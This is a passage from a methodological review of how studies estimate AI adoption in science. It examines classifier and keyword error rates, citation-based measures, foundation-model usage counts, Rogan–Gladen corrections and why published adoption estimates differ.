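The paper also reports 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and concludes from this that the study is unlikely to overestimate AI adoption. The two figures are almost certainly swapped. With a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 97.9%, the model misses about 2 of every 100 real AI papers and wrongly adds about 16 others. That is nearly eight false positives for every false negative, roughly the same ratio as between the two published figures. These errors inflate the count by about 14% in this sample. Their effect is probably larger in the full collection, where AI papers are much rarer, though the model also misses papers whose abstracts don't mention their AI methods, which lowers the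 count.

The documented mistakes include "artificial limb" and "artificial noise", which share a word with "artificial intelligence". Reports on journal special issues also caused errors. Copying out the method sentences does not always help with a review of AI research, since "we examined 60 studies that used deep learning" describes a method and mentions AI. The prompt could tell the model to ignore techniques that appear only in the studies under review, but the published prompt does not.

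### Moving a classifier to another field

The arXiv-trained classifier could mislabel veterinary abstracts because its training data included few like them. It could wrongly flag abstracts about "timed AI" (artificial insemination) in dairy cows, the training of guide dogs, or a network of farms that share disease data, since "AI", "training" and "network" are common in computing papers. It could also miss a study of a commercial camera system that detects lameness in cows if the abstract describes the cows' gait and never mentions machine learning.

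A test on arXiv papers can't measure how often such errors occur, because the test set contains no abstracts like these and has a much higher share of AI papers than veterinary journals do. If 2% of veterinary papers used AI, the newer Georgetown classifier's precision would be below 50% even if its error rates were the same as on arXiv. Unfamiliar wording could cause more false positives and misses.

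GPT labels for papers from every field should help the classifier reject ordinary veterinary research. They probably help less with recall, because the training set has only 1,288 AI papers from all of science, and very few of those can have been about animals.

Some tests have used papers from outside arXiv. Hao and colleagues took 220 of their test papers from medicine, and Castro-Torres and colleagues drew about equal numbers of abstracts from the life sciences, health sciences, physical sciences and social sciences. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* combines SciBERT with a decision tree and a list of terms. On hand-labelled papers from Web of Science, this combination found about 97% of the AI papers with a precision of 92%. These results make it plausible that classifiers can work outside computing, but an average over many fields can hide a poor result in one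 of them.

The best remedy is to hand-label papers from the field being studied, but this takes a lot of reading where AI is rare. If 3% of veterinary papers use AI, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 30 that do. If the classifier finds 24 of them, its estimated recall is 80%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. To halve that margin of error, an analyst would have to read about 4,000 abstracts.

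### Cost, repeatability and change over time

The scores below come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Study | Source of the labels or rule | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeberl and colleagues, keywords | Hand-made list of terms | arXiv papers | 79% | 62% | 0.69 |
| Schoeberl and colleagues, classifier | arXiv tags | arXiv papers | 89% | 87% | 0.88 |
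| Toney-Wails and colleagues | GPT's labels | GPT-labelled papers from all fields | 70% | 92% | 0.80 |
| Hao and colleagues | AI journals and conferences | Expert-labelled natural science papers | – | – | 0.875 |
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | Written instructions | Hand-coded abstracts from all fields | 85.8% | 97.9% | 0.914 |

A keyword search takes almost no computing power to run, but a good keyword list takes a long time to build and maintain. A classifier trained on arXiv papers needs little upkeep because authors keep tagging new papers. Training it takes some computing power, but it then labels each paper quickly.

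Language models need much more computing power than smaller classifiers. Castro-Torres and colleagues used 96 graphics processors for about 92 hours, or roughly 8,800 processor-hours, to cover 227 million works and three versions of the prompt. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $18,000. A research institute could afford this for a job this size, but it is a lot for one analyst who wants to try a different definition of AI. Toney-Wails and colleagues kept costs down by using GPT only to label a sample and the smaller classifier for the rest.

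Keyword searches are also the easiest to repeat and explain. Anyone with the list and the same data gets the same papers, and can see which term brought in each one. A classifier gives repeatable results if its developers publish the trained model, but it is harder to tell why it accepted a particular paper. Results from commercial chatbots are the hardest to repeat, because a company can change or withdraw the chatbot. The GPT-trained classifier avoids much of this problem, since other researchers could reuse the saved labels even after OpenAI had retired the chatbots. Castro-Torres and colleagues could keep their own copy of Qwen and run exactly the same model again.

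Forecasters most need a method that works equally well for every year. Dunham and colleagues found that their keyword list, written in 2019, had an F1 score of 0.61 for papers from that year and did steadily worse on older ones. Their classifier also did better on recent papers, mainly because arXiv has far more recent AI papers to train on. Both methods could therefore exaggerate growth. If recall were 70% for 2012 and 87% for 2022, a tenfold rise in AI papers would look more than twelvefold. Dunham and colleagues suggest checking a trend by training a separate classifier for each period.

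Updating a classifier can also change the labels of old papers, so a forecaster should take the whole series from one version of the OpenAlex overlay. The same applies to OpenAlex's own subject tags.

Language models can also pick out narrower topics. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find papers on the development of large language models. The model summarised each paper in a sentence, then classified the summary. In their test, this method had a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%, and it required far fewer labelled papers than training a classifier would have.

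To save money, ETO runs these prompts only on papers that its ordinary classifier has labelled AI. The same arrangement could work for medicine or agriculture, with a cheap classifier selecting candidates and a language model checking the work each paper reports. But the language model can't recover a paper that the classifier has rejected, so the cutoff in the first step should be well below 0.5. If the classifier accepts only 60% of the AI papers in veterinary journals, the combined recall can't exceed 60%.

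## Tracing AI methods through citations

A paper's reference list can link it to AI research even if its title and abstract don't mention AI. Databases often include this list even when the article is behind a paywall.

### Counting papers that cite AI research

*Translating AI into scientific impact* uses the simplest citation measure, which counts papers that cite any work in OpenAlex's AI subfield. It covers 12.8 million papers outside computer science, published from 2000 to 2024 at 360 institutions with a long record in AI, and about 9.3% of them cited such work. The share was highest in mathematics, followed by geology and psychology, and much lower in medicine, chemistry and materials science.

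Geology probably ranks high partly because of how OpenAlex defines AI. Its AI subfield includes the topics "Seismology and Earthquake Studies", "Geochemistry and Geologic Mapping" and "Solar Radiation and Photovoltaics", so a geology paper that cites an ordinary earthquake study can count as citing AI. But the subfield has no topic for computer vision, so a wheat-rust paper whose only AI reference is to an image-recognition network might not count. The researchers acknowledge that the subfield may miss related work and include papers only loosely related to AI. They also note that references don't fully capture the use of AI tools, models and code.

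Citing one AI work is a low threshold, and papers with longer reference lists are more likely to meet it. The median paper in the study has about 32 references. Suppose each reference has a 0.3% chance of being an AI work. A paper with 30 references then has about a 9% chance of citing at least one, and a paper with 50 has a 14% chance. If reference lists in a field get longer, the measure rises even if interest in AI hasn't changed. The researchers therefore also calculate the share of each paper's references that are AI works, which averages roughly 9% among papers that cite any.

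Results from Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that citations can be a poor sign of AI use. By their estimates, about 75% of works that use AI cite at least one computer science work, but so do up to 30% of works that don't. In a field where 50 of 1,000 papers use AI, counting every paper that cites computer science would find about 38 of the 50. It could also add as many as 285 papers that don't use AI, in which case only 12% of the papers counted would use it. Counting only citations to AI research would include fewer papers that don't use AI, but it would also miss more of those that do.

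### Following citations forward

An analyst can also start from known AI papers and look at who cites them. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) traces 7,332 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, to 792,018 citing works. It measures spread by composition, the share of a paper's citing works that come from outside AI, and by reach, the share of papers in a group that have at least one citing work from outside AI. The group with the greatest reach was not among those with the highest share of outside citations. In that group, 52% of the papers had at least one citation from healthcare and 17% had at least one from biology. But the conference papers have an average of 108 citing works each, so one citation from healthcare is weak evidence that anyone in healthcare uses the method.

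Citations can also show how far AI work travels within a field. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, placed 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 on a map where papers with similar titles and abstracts lie close together. About 3% of them contained AI keywords. For each paper with at least three citations, Fontaine measured how widely the citing papers were scattered:

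Spread = √(sum of d² / N)

Here N is the number of citing papers and d is the distance on the map from the cited paper to each of them. Fontaine then divided the result by the distance to the farthest paper, so that papers near the edge would not score higher just because of their position.

Since the 1990s, citations to AI papers in neuroscience journals have mostly come from more closely related research than citations to other papers have. Fontaine concludes that AI tools produced in one subfield of neuroscience rarely transfer to another. However, the data include only papers in neuroscience journals. If a specialist in Parkinson's disease and a specialist in vision adopt the same neural network, each will probably cite the computer scientists who invented it rather than the other specialist, and the data exclude those citations. The study is therefore better evidence of how neuroscientists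 cite each other's AI papers than of how AI methods spread among them.

### Why a paper cites a model

The citation context, meaning the sentences around a reference, usually shows why the author cited the work. Three invented sentences might all cite ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015:

- "Networks such as ResNet have transformed image recognition" only gives background.
- "We used ResNet to turn each scan into a list of features" reports use of the model as it is.
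- "We fine-tuned ResNet on 4,000 brain scans" reports that the authors customised it.

Researchers have been automating this judgement since at least 2006. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested eight open language models on two collections of human-labelled citations, one with six categories and one with three. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. The best prompts reached 0.62 and 0.76, while smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.70 and 0.85.

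All eight language models did worse when they received only abstracts or author lists instead of the citation sentence. Analysts therefore can't use freely available metadata to get around closed full text. Bezerra and Amancio also report that a 2025 study by Fogelson and colleagues found substantial disagreement between leading language models on the same citations, so the count can depend on the model.

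### Half a million papers that cite foundation models

Trišović and colleagues used citation contexts to measure how scientists use foundation models. They published their results in November 2025 as *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* and later revised the study under the title *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*.

The researchers started with 2,100 AI systems listed by Epoch AI, a research group, and kept those that met their definition of a foundation model. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, qualified, but the original Transformer, the design behind most current language models, did not, because its inventors had published an architecture and not a pretrained model. The researchers then used Semantic Scholar to find the papers citing each model's paper, and extracted three sentences around each citation in the papers they could read.

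The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label each citation from three sentences of context. They prompted it to pretend to be the paper's author and say whether the author had cited an AI model as background, used it without changing its weights, or trained it further. They had also tried giving a model the whole paper and treating every citation in an introduction as background, but the three-sentence context worked best.

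A paper counts as customisation if any of its contexts has that label, as use if it has a use label but no customisation label, and otherwise as background. Adoption here means using or customising a foundation model, which is much narrower than adopting any AI method, so a wheat-rust network trained from scratch would not count.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 1,942 | 1,629 |
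| Citing papers | 268,694 | 522,248 |
| Citation contexts | 736,161 | 1,432,152 |
| Adoption at the start | 0.03% of publications (2015) | 0.06% of publications (2016) |
| Adoption in 2024 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Overstatement by raw citation counts, over five years | 141% | 160% |

The revised version covers almost twice as many papers from a shorter list of models, but the estimate for 2024 barely changed. Its figures imply adoption grew by about 50% a year from 2016 to 2024. In 2024, adopting papers that used a model unmodified made up 1.1% of all publications, and the rest, which customised one, made up 0.3%. For comparison, Trišović and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of biomedical studies use microscopy.

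Adoption in 2024 was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering. In medicine it was 1.5%, according to the study's first version, which was close to the average for all publications. The study counts a paper in every field that Semantic Scholar assigns to it, so the medical figure includes work on medical images by computer scientists. The main results don't cover agriculture.

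An overstatement of 160% means that for every 100 papers that adopted a foundation model, 260 cited one. The gap has narrowed since 2016, when 0.19% of publications cited a model only as background and 0.06% adopted one, so about four papers cited a model for every one that adopted it. By 2024 the shares were 2.5% and 1.5%, and the ratio had fallen below three to one. Over those eight years, raw citations grew about 16-fold and adoption about 25-fold. A forecaster relying on raw citations would therefore have greatly overestimated the level of adoption and underestimated its growth.

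### From sentence errors to paper errors

The labels need correcting, because one wrongly labelled sentence is enough to turn a background paper into an adopting one. In a hand-labelled sample, GPT-4.1-mini marked 2.8% of background sentences as use and 1.8% as customisation, 4.6% in all. If errors in different sentences are independent, the chance that a background paper with n citing sentences gets at least one false mark is:

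1 − (1 − 0.046)^n

| Citing sentences in the paper | Chance of at least one false mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 9 | 35% |
| 13 | 46% |

This formula alone can't correct the count, because nobody knows how many of the papers really are background papers. Trišović and colleagues therefore combined it with hand checks, using Bayes' theorem, a rule for reversing conditional probabilities. They concentrated on papers with exactly one marked sentence, since a person has to check only that sentence to know whether the paper's label is right. For papers with a given number of citing sentences:

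P(false) = P(false | one mark) × P(one mark) / P(one mark | false)

"False" means that the paper adopted no model but has at least one false mark. "One mark" means that exactly one of its sentences is marked as use or customisation. The first term on the right comes from the hand checks and the second from counting papers. The third follows from the error rate r of 4.6%:

P(one mark | false) = n × r × (1 − r)^(n − 1) / (1 − (1 − r)^n)

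With nine citing sentences, this is 0.82, so 82% of the falsely labelled papers should have exactly one false mark.

Suppose 1,000 papers each have nine citing sentences, and 250 of them have exactly one marked sentence. If hand checks show that 70% of those marks are wrong, 175 papers with one mark are falsely labelled. Dividing 175 by 0.82 to include papers with two or more false marks gives about 213. The researchers would then move 213 papers from adoption to background. They did this for each number of citing sentences and combined the results, weighting each by how common that number was.

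Without the correction, the study would have overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124% over five years. The overstatement is larger for customisation because it is rarer. In a few groups of papers with very little adoption, the expected number of false positives exceeded the number of papers labelled as adopting. The researchers give no adoption levels for those groups.

The correction is uncertain. The team checked 20 sentences for each type of mark at each of five paper lengths (1, 3, 5, 9 and 13 citing sentences) and estimated the values in between. A result of 70% from 20 sentences has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Errors may also cluster in papers with unusual wording, in which case fewer papers would have a false mark than the formula predicts.

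Trišović and colleagues did not correct for adoption that the model missed. They argue that missing 5% of customising papers would only reduce a true share of 0.32% to 0.30%, while a 5% false-positive rate among the other papers could raise a share of 0.30% to 0.48%. They also note that adopting papers average 2.9 sentences that show adoption, and that the model would have to miss all of them to overlook a paper.

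However, 5% looks optimistic. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, used the same model and almost the same prompt and measured a recall of only 57.6%. If that recall applies to single sentences and the errors are independent, the method misses about 8% of papers with three adoption sentences but 42% of papers with only one. Short radiology articles that cite their network once, in the methods section, are among the most likely to be missed, so the figure for medicine could be too low.

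### Standing in for closed papers

To allow for closed papers, the researchers gave each paper they could read a weight. For a given model and year, the basic weight is:

Weight = all papers citing the model / citing papers the researchers could read

If 600 papers cited a model in 2023 and 150 were readable, each readable paper gets a weight of four. When a paper cites several models, the study uses only the largest weight, which tends to make the total too low.

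The weights are based on the assumption that readable and closed papers use a model equally often. This is doubtful because many readable papers are preprints, and researchers who post preprints may work more closely with computer scientists. If they do, the weighted estimate of adoption would be too high. The researchers could test the assumption by obtaining a few hundred closed papers through a university library and labelling them the same way.

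### How old the models are and how long they last

Scientists mostly use models that are several years old. The average age at use was 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics. A supplementary table limited to more recent papers gives 6.3 years for medicine, where ResNet accounted for 14% of adoptions and AlphaFold for 10%.

The models scientists adopt are also small. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of them had fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while nearly three-quarters of those developers were building had at least a billion. Test results for the newest systems are therefore for models that few published studies had used by then. This may be changing, because the use of closed models, many of them very large, grew more than fivefold a year from 2020 to 2023, though from a low base.

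The average age could be six years even if some doctors tried each new model within months, as long as most kept using ResNet. To measure how long a new model takes to reach medicine, an analyst therefore has to follow each model from its release.

Trišović did this for 62 language models. Of 108,514 papers that cited them, 22,504 had used or customised one. For each model, Trišović counted the adopting papers in each year up to 2025, divided the counts by the highest year's count, and fitted a curve:

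Adoption = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × age²

If b₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at age −b₁ / (2b₂) and then falls. For models released in 2022, b₁ was 1.05 and b₂ was −0.26, so the peak comes at about two years. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its adoption stays above half its peak.

| Release year | Age at peak adoption |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 2.9 years |
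| 2022 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 1.5 years |

With each later release year, a model's time to peak was 27% shorter and its lifespan 23% shorter. Its size, design and openness made little difference once Trišović accounted for release year.

Part of this acceleration could be an artifact of the data. A model released in 2023 could not have peaked at age four by the end of 2025. Trišović left out models whose adoption was still rising and repeated the analysis with only those that had at least four years of data. The time to peak then shortened by 18% per release year instead of 27%. Late indexing may also have exaggerated the trend. The data date from February 2026, when Semantic Scholar probably still lacked many papers from 2025, and missing papers would make every model appear to decline that year. Models from 2023 had only three yearly counts, so an incomplete last year could easily create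 a false peak. Scientists are probably replacing language models faster than before, but perhaps not as fast as the main figures imply.

The results may not apply to medicine, where image models have a larger role. ResNet was still the most used model there about a decade after its release. BERT is not among the 62 because Trišović excluded 2018, a year with only two models in the sample. Faster turnover creates a practical problem for anyone who tracks a fixed list of models. When scientists replace an old model with one that isn't on the list, the count falls even though their use of AI has not fallen.

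### Uses that citations miss or misread

Some authors cite a famous model out of courtesy or to show that they know the literature. Of the main objections to citation counts, Trišović and colleagues answer this one best, because their labels put such references in the background category. The labels are less helpful when a model is the object of a study. A paper that tests whether GPT-4 can pass a medical exam would probably count as use, even if no doctor relies on GPT-4.

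Authors may also cite a model once in the introduction and use it later without citing it again. The researchers acknowledge that they can't detect this, because they label only the text around citations. Radiologists might instead cite an earlier radiology study that used the same network and leave out the computer science paper that introduced it. A count of citations to the computer science paper would then miss their study. *Translating AI into scientific impact* provides tentative evidence that papers from institutions with stronger AI research are more likely to make this substitution.

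Researchers also tend to stop citing the original paper once a method is common knowledge, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) uses machine learning to find passages that clearly refer to a discovery without citing the paper behind it. These hidden citations occurred in all the disciplines studied and were more common for more widely used ideas. Citation counts could therefore level off while a method is still spreading.

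Trišović and colleagues acknowledge that they miss uncited use but don't estimate how much there is. Trišović argues that missing references make the shortening of lifespans look smaller than it is, because older models lose more citations than newer ones. That may be true of models that have become routine, such as RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. It is less certain for recent chatbots, which scientists can easily name without citing anything.

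The researchers find citing papers through the paper that introduced each model, so they can also miss studies that use models released without one. Their list includes such models, which were announced only in a blog post or a software repository. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a blog post, so a study that used it and cited only the company's website would probably not appear. Commercial medical software creates a similar problem. If the hospital in the brain-scan example bought its program, the radiologists might name the manufacturer and cite no AI research.

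The study does not correct for these missing models. An analyst could estimate how much AI use the method misses by searching the full text of a random sample of papers for the names of models and products, then checking how many of the papers that used one also cited a paper the method would recognise. If only 60% did, the method would miss at least 40% of the use that authors report by name.

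## From labelled papers to an estimate of how common AI is

Every method of finding AI papers misses some and wrongly labels others, so the share of papers labelled as AI rarely equals the true share of AI papers. An analyst who knows how often each error occurs can correct for it. Corrected estimates can still differ several-fold, because researchers count different things, read different parts of the paper and divide by different totals.

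### Correcting for both kinds of error

A program finds a share of the real AI papers equal to its recall, and it mislabels a share of the other papers equal to 1 minus its specificity. The labelled share is the sum of the two groups:

Labelled share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

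Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease.

The keyword search in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* labelled 9.0% of the test papers as AI, with a recall of 62.1% and a specificity of 97.9%:

True share = (0.090 + 0.979 − 1) / (0.621 + 0.979 − 1) = 0.069 / 0.600 = 11.5%

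This is exactly the share that the language model found, as it must be, because the error rates come from the same papers. The formula becomes useful for papers that nobody has checked. Suppose the same search labels 3% of the papers in a collection of agronomy journals:

True share = (0.030 + 0.979 − 1) / 0.600 = 0.009 / 0.600 = 1.5%

The correction raises the first figure by more than a quarter and halves the second. The search mislabels about 2.1% of non-AI papers as AI, and these make up about two-thirds of the papers it finds in the agronomy journals. When about 5% of papers are AI papers, the search wrongly includes about as many papers as it misses. The raw count is too high when AI papers are rarer than that and too low when they are more common.

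The raw count therefore also understates growth. If AI's true share of a field rose from 1% to 10%, this search would label 2.7% of papers as AI at the start and 8.1% at the end, an apparent threefold rise.

Where AI is rare, the estimate depends mostly on specificity. In the agronomy example, a specificity of 97% would give an estimate of zero, and 99% would give 3.3%. Changing the recall by ten percentage points up or down only moves the estimate to between 1.3% and 1.8%. If the search labelled fewer than 2.1% of the papers, the formula would return a negative number, a sign that the assumed specificity is too low for that field.

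### Why error rates may not carry over

The agronomy estimate assumes, with little reason, that the search makes mistakes as often in agronomy as in papers that acknowledge a supercomputer. The search term "unmanned aerial vehicle" would wrongly match a study that photographs wheat from a drone and has people examine the pictures, and "behavioral analysis" could wrongly match a veterinary study of stress in pigs. But "objective function" and "distributed processing" are probably much more common in supercomputing papers than in either field. The specificity in agronomy could therefore be higher or lower than 97.9%, and a difference of one percentage point is enough to change the conclusion.

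Error rates can vary widely even within one field. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how much of the computer science on arXiv was written by language models. One of their two methods uses adjectives to estimate the share for a whole group of papers. They ran it on papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and treated any machine-written share it reported as error. It attributed 13.1% of review papers to language models, but only 1.9% of other papers.

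Elazar and Antoniak then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately, assuming that the method misses nothing. Their corrected estimate for reviews from 2023 to 2025 is 21.4%, which implies a raw figure of about 32%. Using the other papers' error rate for the reviews would have lowered the figure only to about 30%.

Analysts could use this test for recent AI methods. For example, researchers introduced the transformer design in 2017, so a search for "transformer" should find no AI in earlier papers. Any earlier papers it does find, such as studies of electrical transformers, are false matches, and counting them shows how common such errors are in each field. The test doesn't work for AI in general, because people were working on AI throughout the period the databases cover.

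A more direct solution is to read papers from the field in question, some with the AI label and some without. The true share then follows without any borrowed error rates:

True share = labelled share × precision + unlabelled share × share of AI papers among the unlabelled

### What a balanced test sample hides

Castro-Torres and colleagues report that their language model found 97.9% of the AI papers in a test on 911 abstracts. But they chose roughly equal numbers of abstracts for each of the model's three labels, so AI papers were much more common in the test than in the full collection, where the model's recall is much lower.

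The published percentages are precise enough to rebuild the counts. The paper gives error rates of 6.7% and 0.88%, which correspond to 61 and 8 of the 911 abstracts. Given its precision of 85.8% and recall of 97.9%, there must have been 369 correctly labelled AI papers, 61 false positives and 8 misses. No set of counts fits the two error rates as named, so the paper must have swapped their names. The rebuilt counts also give a kappa of 0.85, which matches the paper.

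The researchers sampled labelled and unlabelled abstracts separately, so each sample represents its own part of the collection. Of the 430 labelled abstracts, 85.8% came from AI papers, compared with 8 of the 481 unlabelled ones (1.7%). The last column of the table applies these two rates to 10,000 works of which the model labels 4% as AI, close to the shares for the life and health sciences in 2024.

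| | Test sample | 10,000 works, 4% labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI, really AI | 369 | 343 |
| Labelled AI, not AI | 61 | 57 |
| Not labelled, really AI | 8 | 160 |
| Not labelled, not AI | 473 | 9,440 |
| Precision | 86% | 86% |
| Recall | 98% | 68% |
| Specificity | 89% | 99.4% |

An error rate of 1.7% produces 160 missed papers among 9,600 abstracts, though it hardly matters among 481. The model labels 400 papers as AI when 503 are, so its count is about 20% too low. In the test sample, its count was 14% too high.

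This is the reverse of what happened with the keyword search, where false positives made up a growing share of the matches as AI became rarer, because that calculation held specificity fixed. Here the sampling holds precision fixed, so specificity rises as the labelled group shrinks. Putting the test sample's own recall and specificity into the Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimate of minus 9% for the share of works that use AI.

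The 68% recall estimate is based on only eight missed papers. By chance, that count could have been as low as three or four or as high as fifteen or sixteen, so the recall could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. The estimate also depends on the reference labels, because the model influenced the final ones. The model missed about 14 papers when measured against the coders' own labels, which lowers the recall for the collection to about 54%.

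The number of abstracts in the test is also uncertain. In the rebuilt counts, the model labels 47% of the 911 abstracts as AI, although the design called for about a third. The researchers may have scored this task only on abstracts that report a method. The percentages are equally consistent with 568 abstracts and five misses. With 568 abstracts, the estimated recall would still be 68%, but the range around it would be wider.

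Castro-Torres and colleagues relied on the swapped figures when they ruled out an overestimate, but the reweighted counts still suggest that their estimates of AI adoption are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Abstracts against full texts

Even a recall of 68% covers only papers whose use of AI a reader could detect from the abstract. It leaves out papers that mention a neural network only in the methods section.

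To see how much abstracts leave out, Castro-Torres and colleagues compared abstracts and full texts for 347,522 articles published in *PLOS ONE* from 2003 to 2024. A program found the methods section in 95.5% of the articles by searching the headings for words such as "methods" or "procedure". For the rest, another program picked the sections closest in meaning to a description of methods. The language model then classified the text much as it had classified the abstracts.

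It found AI methods in 7,202 abstracts (2.1%) and 26,390 full texts (7.6%).

| Domain | AI according to abstract | AI according to full text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 5.0% | 17.0% | 3.4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.4% | 11.2% | 4.7 |
| Life sciences | 1.6% | 7.1% | 4.4 |
| Medical sciences | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 |
| All articles | 2.1% | 7.6% | 3.7 |

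AI appears about as common in the life sciences as in medicine when measured by abstracts, but more than 1.5 times as common when measured by full texts. One possible reason is that biologists often use AI for a single step, such as counting cells in microscope images, and see no need to mention it in the abstract.

Nobody checked the full-text labels for false positives, and the model had many more chances to make them than it did with abstracts. It was instructed to look for any sentence that mentioned a method related to AI. An abstract usually has two or three sentences on methods, while a methods section can run to several pages. At least 19,188 articles received the AI label from their full text but not from their abstract. Reading a random 200 of them would give an estimate of how many use AI.

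By the Rogan–Gladen formula, if the full-text method found every AI paper but mislabelled 3% of the others, the true share would be 4.7%, still more than twice the share from abstracts. False positives could explain the whole gap between the full-text and abstract shares only if the model mislabelled about 5.6% of the non-AI articles. Its reweighted false-positive rate on abstracts is below 1%.

The supercomputing study is somewhat reassuring, since people found explicit evidence of AI use in 195 of 200 full texts that its language model had labelled as AI. But AI was more common in that study's papers, at about 12%, and false positives make up a larger share of positive labels where AI is rarer. Full-text labelling can also miss methods. In about 4% of the *PLOS ONE* articles, the model found methods in the abstract but none in the full text, presumably because the program had picked out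 the wrong section.

The full-text rate would probably be lower in other journals. Castro-Torres and colleagues doubt that AI adoption in science as a whole is as high as 7.6%, because *PLOS ONE* mostly publishes empirical, quantitative research. The share rose over time in both abstracts and full texts, which they describe as the same trend, but the rates of growth differed. Between the years up to 2019 and the period from 2020 to 2024, the share grew about fourfold in abstracts and about twofold in full texts. A forecaster who extrapolated from abstracts would therefore expect AI to spread much faster than one who used full texts.

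### Why published estimates differ

The highest of the widely quoted estimates comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. For *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (2023), Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues used The Lens, a free database that combines records from PubMed, Crossref, Microsoft's former academic database and other sources. They started with 224 million works from 1960 to 2021 and removed 87 million that were not peer-reviewed articles, books, chapters or conference papers. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of the remaining 137 million for the OECD's 214 AI phrases.

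About 3.1 million works contained at least one of the phrases. AI's share of each year's publications was 0.02% in 1960, stayed below 1% until 1995, reached 3% in 2017 and rose to 5.3% by 2021. *AI for Science* (2022), also from CSIRO, puts the share at about 5.7% by September 2022.

The table sets this estimate beside three others.

| Study | Estimate | What counts as AI | Collection | Years | Text read | Divided by |
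|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 0.75% | A classifier's AI label | OpenAlex, six natural sciences | 1980–2025, pooled | Title and abstract | All papers in the six sciences |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | 5.3% | One of 214 phrases | The Lens, all fields | 2021 | Title, abstract and keywords | All peer-reviewed works |
| Trišović and colleagues | 1.4% | Use or customisation of a foundation model | Semantic Scholar, all fields | 2024 | Sentences around citations | All publications |
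| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 3.8% | An AI method | OpenAlex, health sciences | 2024 | Abstract | Works that report a method |

Much of the difference between 0.75% and 5.3% disappears once the years and fields match. The 0.75%, which Trišović and colleagues quote as a rate reached "by 2025", is an average over all papers since 1980, most of them from years when AI was rare. Pooling years has a large effect in the data from The Lens, where AI's share for 1960 to 2021 is 2.3%, less than half the figure for 2021 alone. If the natural sciences followed a similar path, an average of 0.75% would correspond to about 1.7% in the most recent year.

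Computer science accounts for much of the rest. Hao and colleagues left it out to study scientists who apply AI, while Hajkowicz and colleagues included it and found AI phrases in 25.7% of its 2021 publications. According to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, 57% of AI publications are in computer science. If we remove computer science from both the AI publications and the total, the 5.3% falls to about 2.6%. This figure is rough because the two studies used different databases and search terms.

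The remaining gap, between about 1.7% and 2.6%, is small enough that the labelling could explain it. An article that discusses AI in medicine without using it still counts if it contains one of the 214 phrases. The choice of phrases also matters. Hajkowicz and colleagues compared theirs with the search terms of Liu and colleagues and found that 113 of the 214 had no counterpart. However, the gap would probably be wider if both figures were for the same year, because the higher one is for 2021 and the lower one for about 2025.

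When studies count similar things, their results are close. Hajkowicz and colleagues cite Stanford's 2020 AI Index, which found that 3.8% of peer-reviewed publications in Scopus were on AI by 2019. Their own figures of 3% for 2017 and 5.3% for 2021 imply about 4% for 2019.

That 3.8% equals the estimate for the health sciences in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Castro-Torres and colleagues divide by works that report a research method, which were only about half of all works in 2024. If the other half used no AI, AI's share of all works in the health sciences was about 1.9%.

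This denominator also changes over time. In the social sciences and humanities, the share of works that report a method rose from about 5% in 1960 to around 50% in 2024. The researchers attribute this partly to more empirical research and partly to better abstracts. If AI's share of works with methods had stayed constant, its share of all works would still have grown tenfold.

### Where the estimates disagree

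The last column of the table uses a common denominator to make the remaining differences easier to see. It assumes that half of the works in each field report a method and that the other half use no AI.

| Field | Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2021, all works | Castro-Torres and colleagues, 2024, works with a method | The same, all works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25.7% | 23.5% | About 12% |
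| Neuroscience | 6.1% | 10% | About 5% |
| Business, management and accounting | 5.0% | 5.7% | About 3% |
| Medicine (2021) or all health sciences (2024) | 2.7% | 3.8% | About 2% |

On this basis, every figure for 2024 is lower than the one for 2021, although AI research grew quickly in between. Some of the gap comes from the definition, because the phrases also pick up works that discuss AI. Some comes from the data, because the Lens figures cover only peer-reviewed works, while the OpenAlex figures include preprints and dissertations. Papers the model missed probably explain part of the rest. Nobody has run both methods on the same papers, so the size of each effect is unknown.

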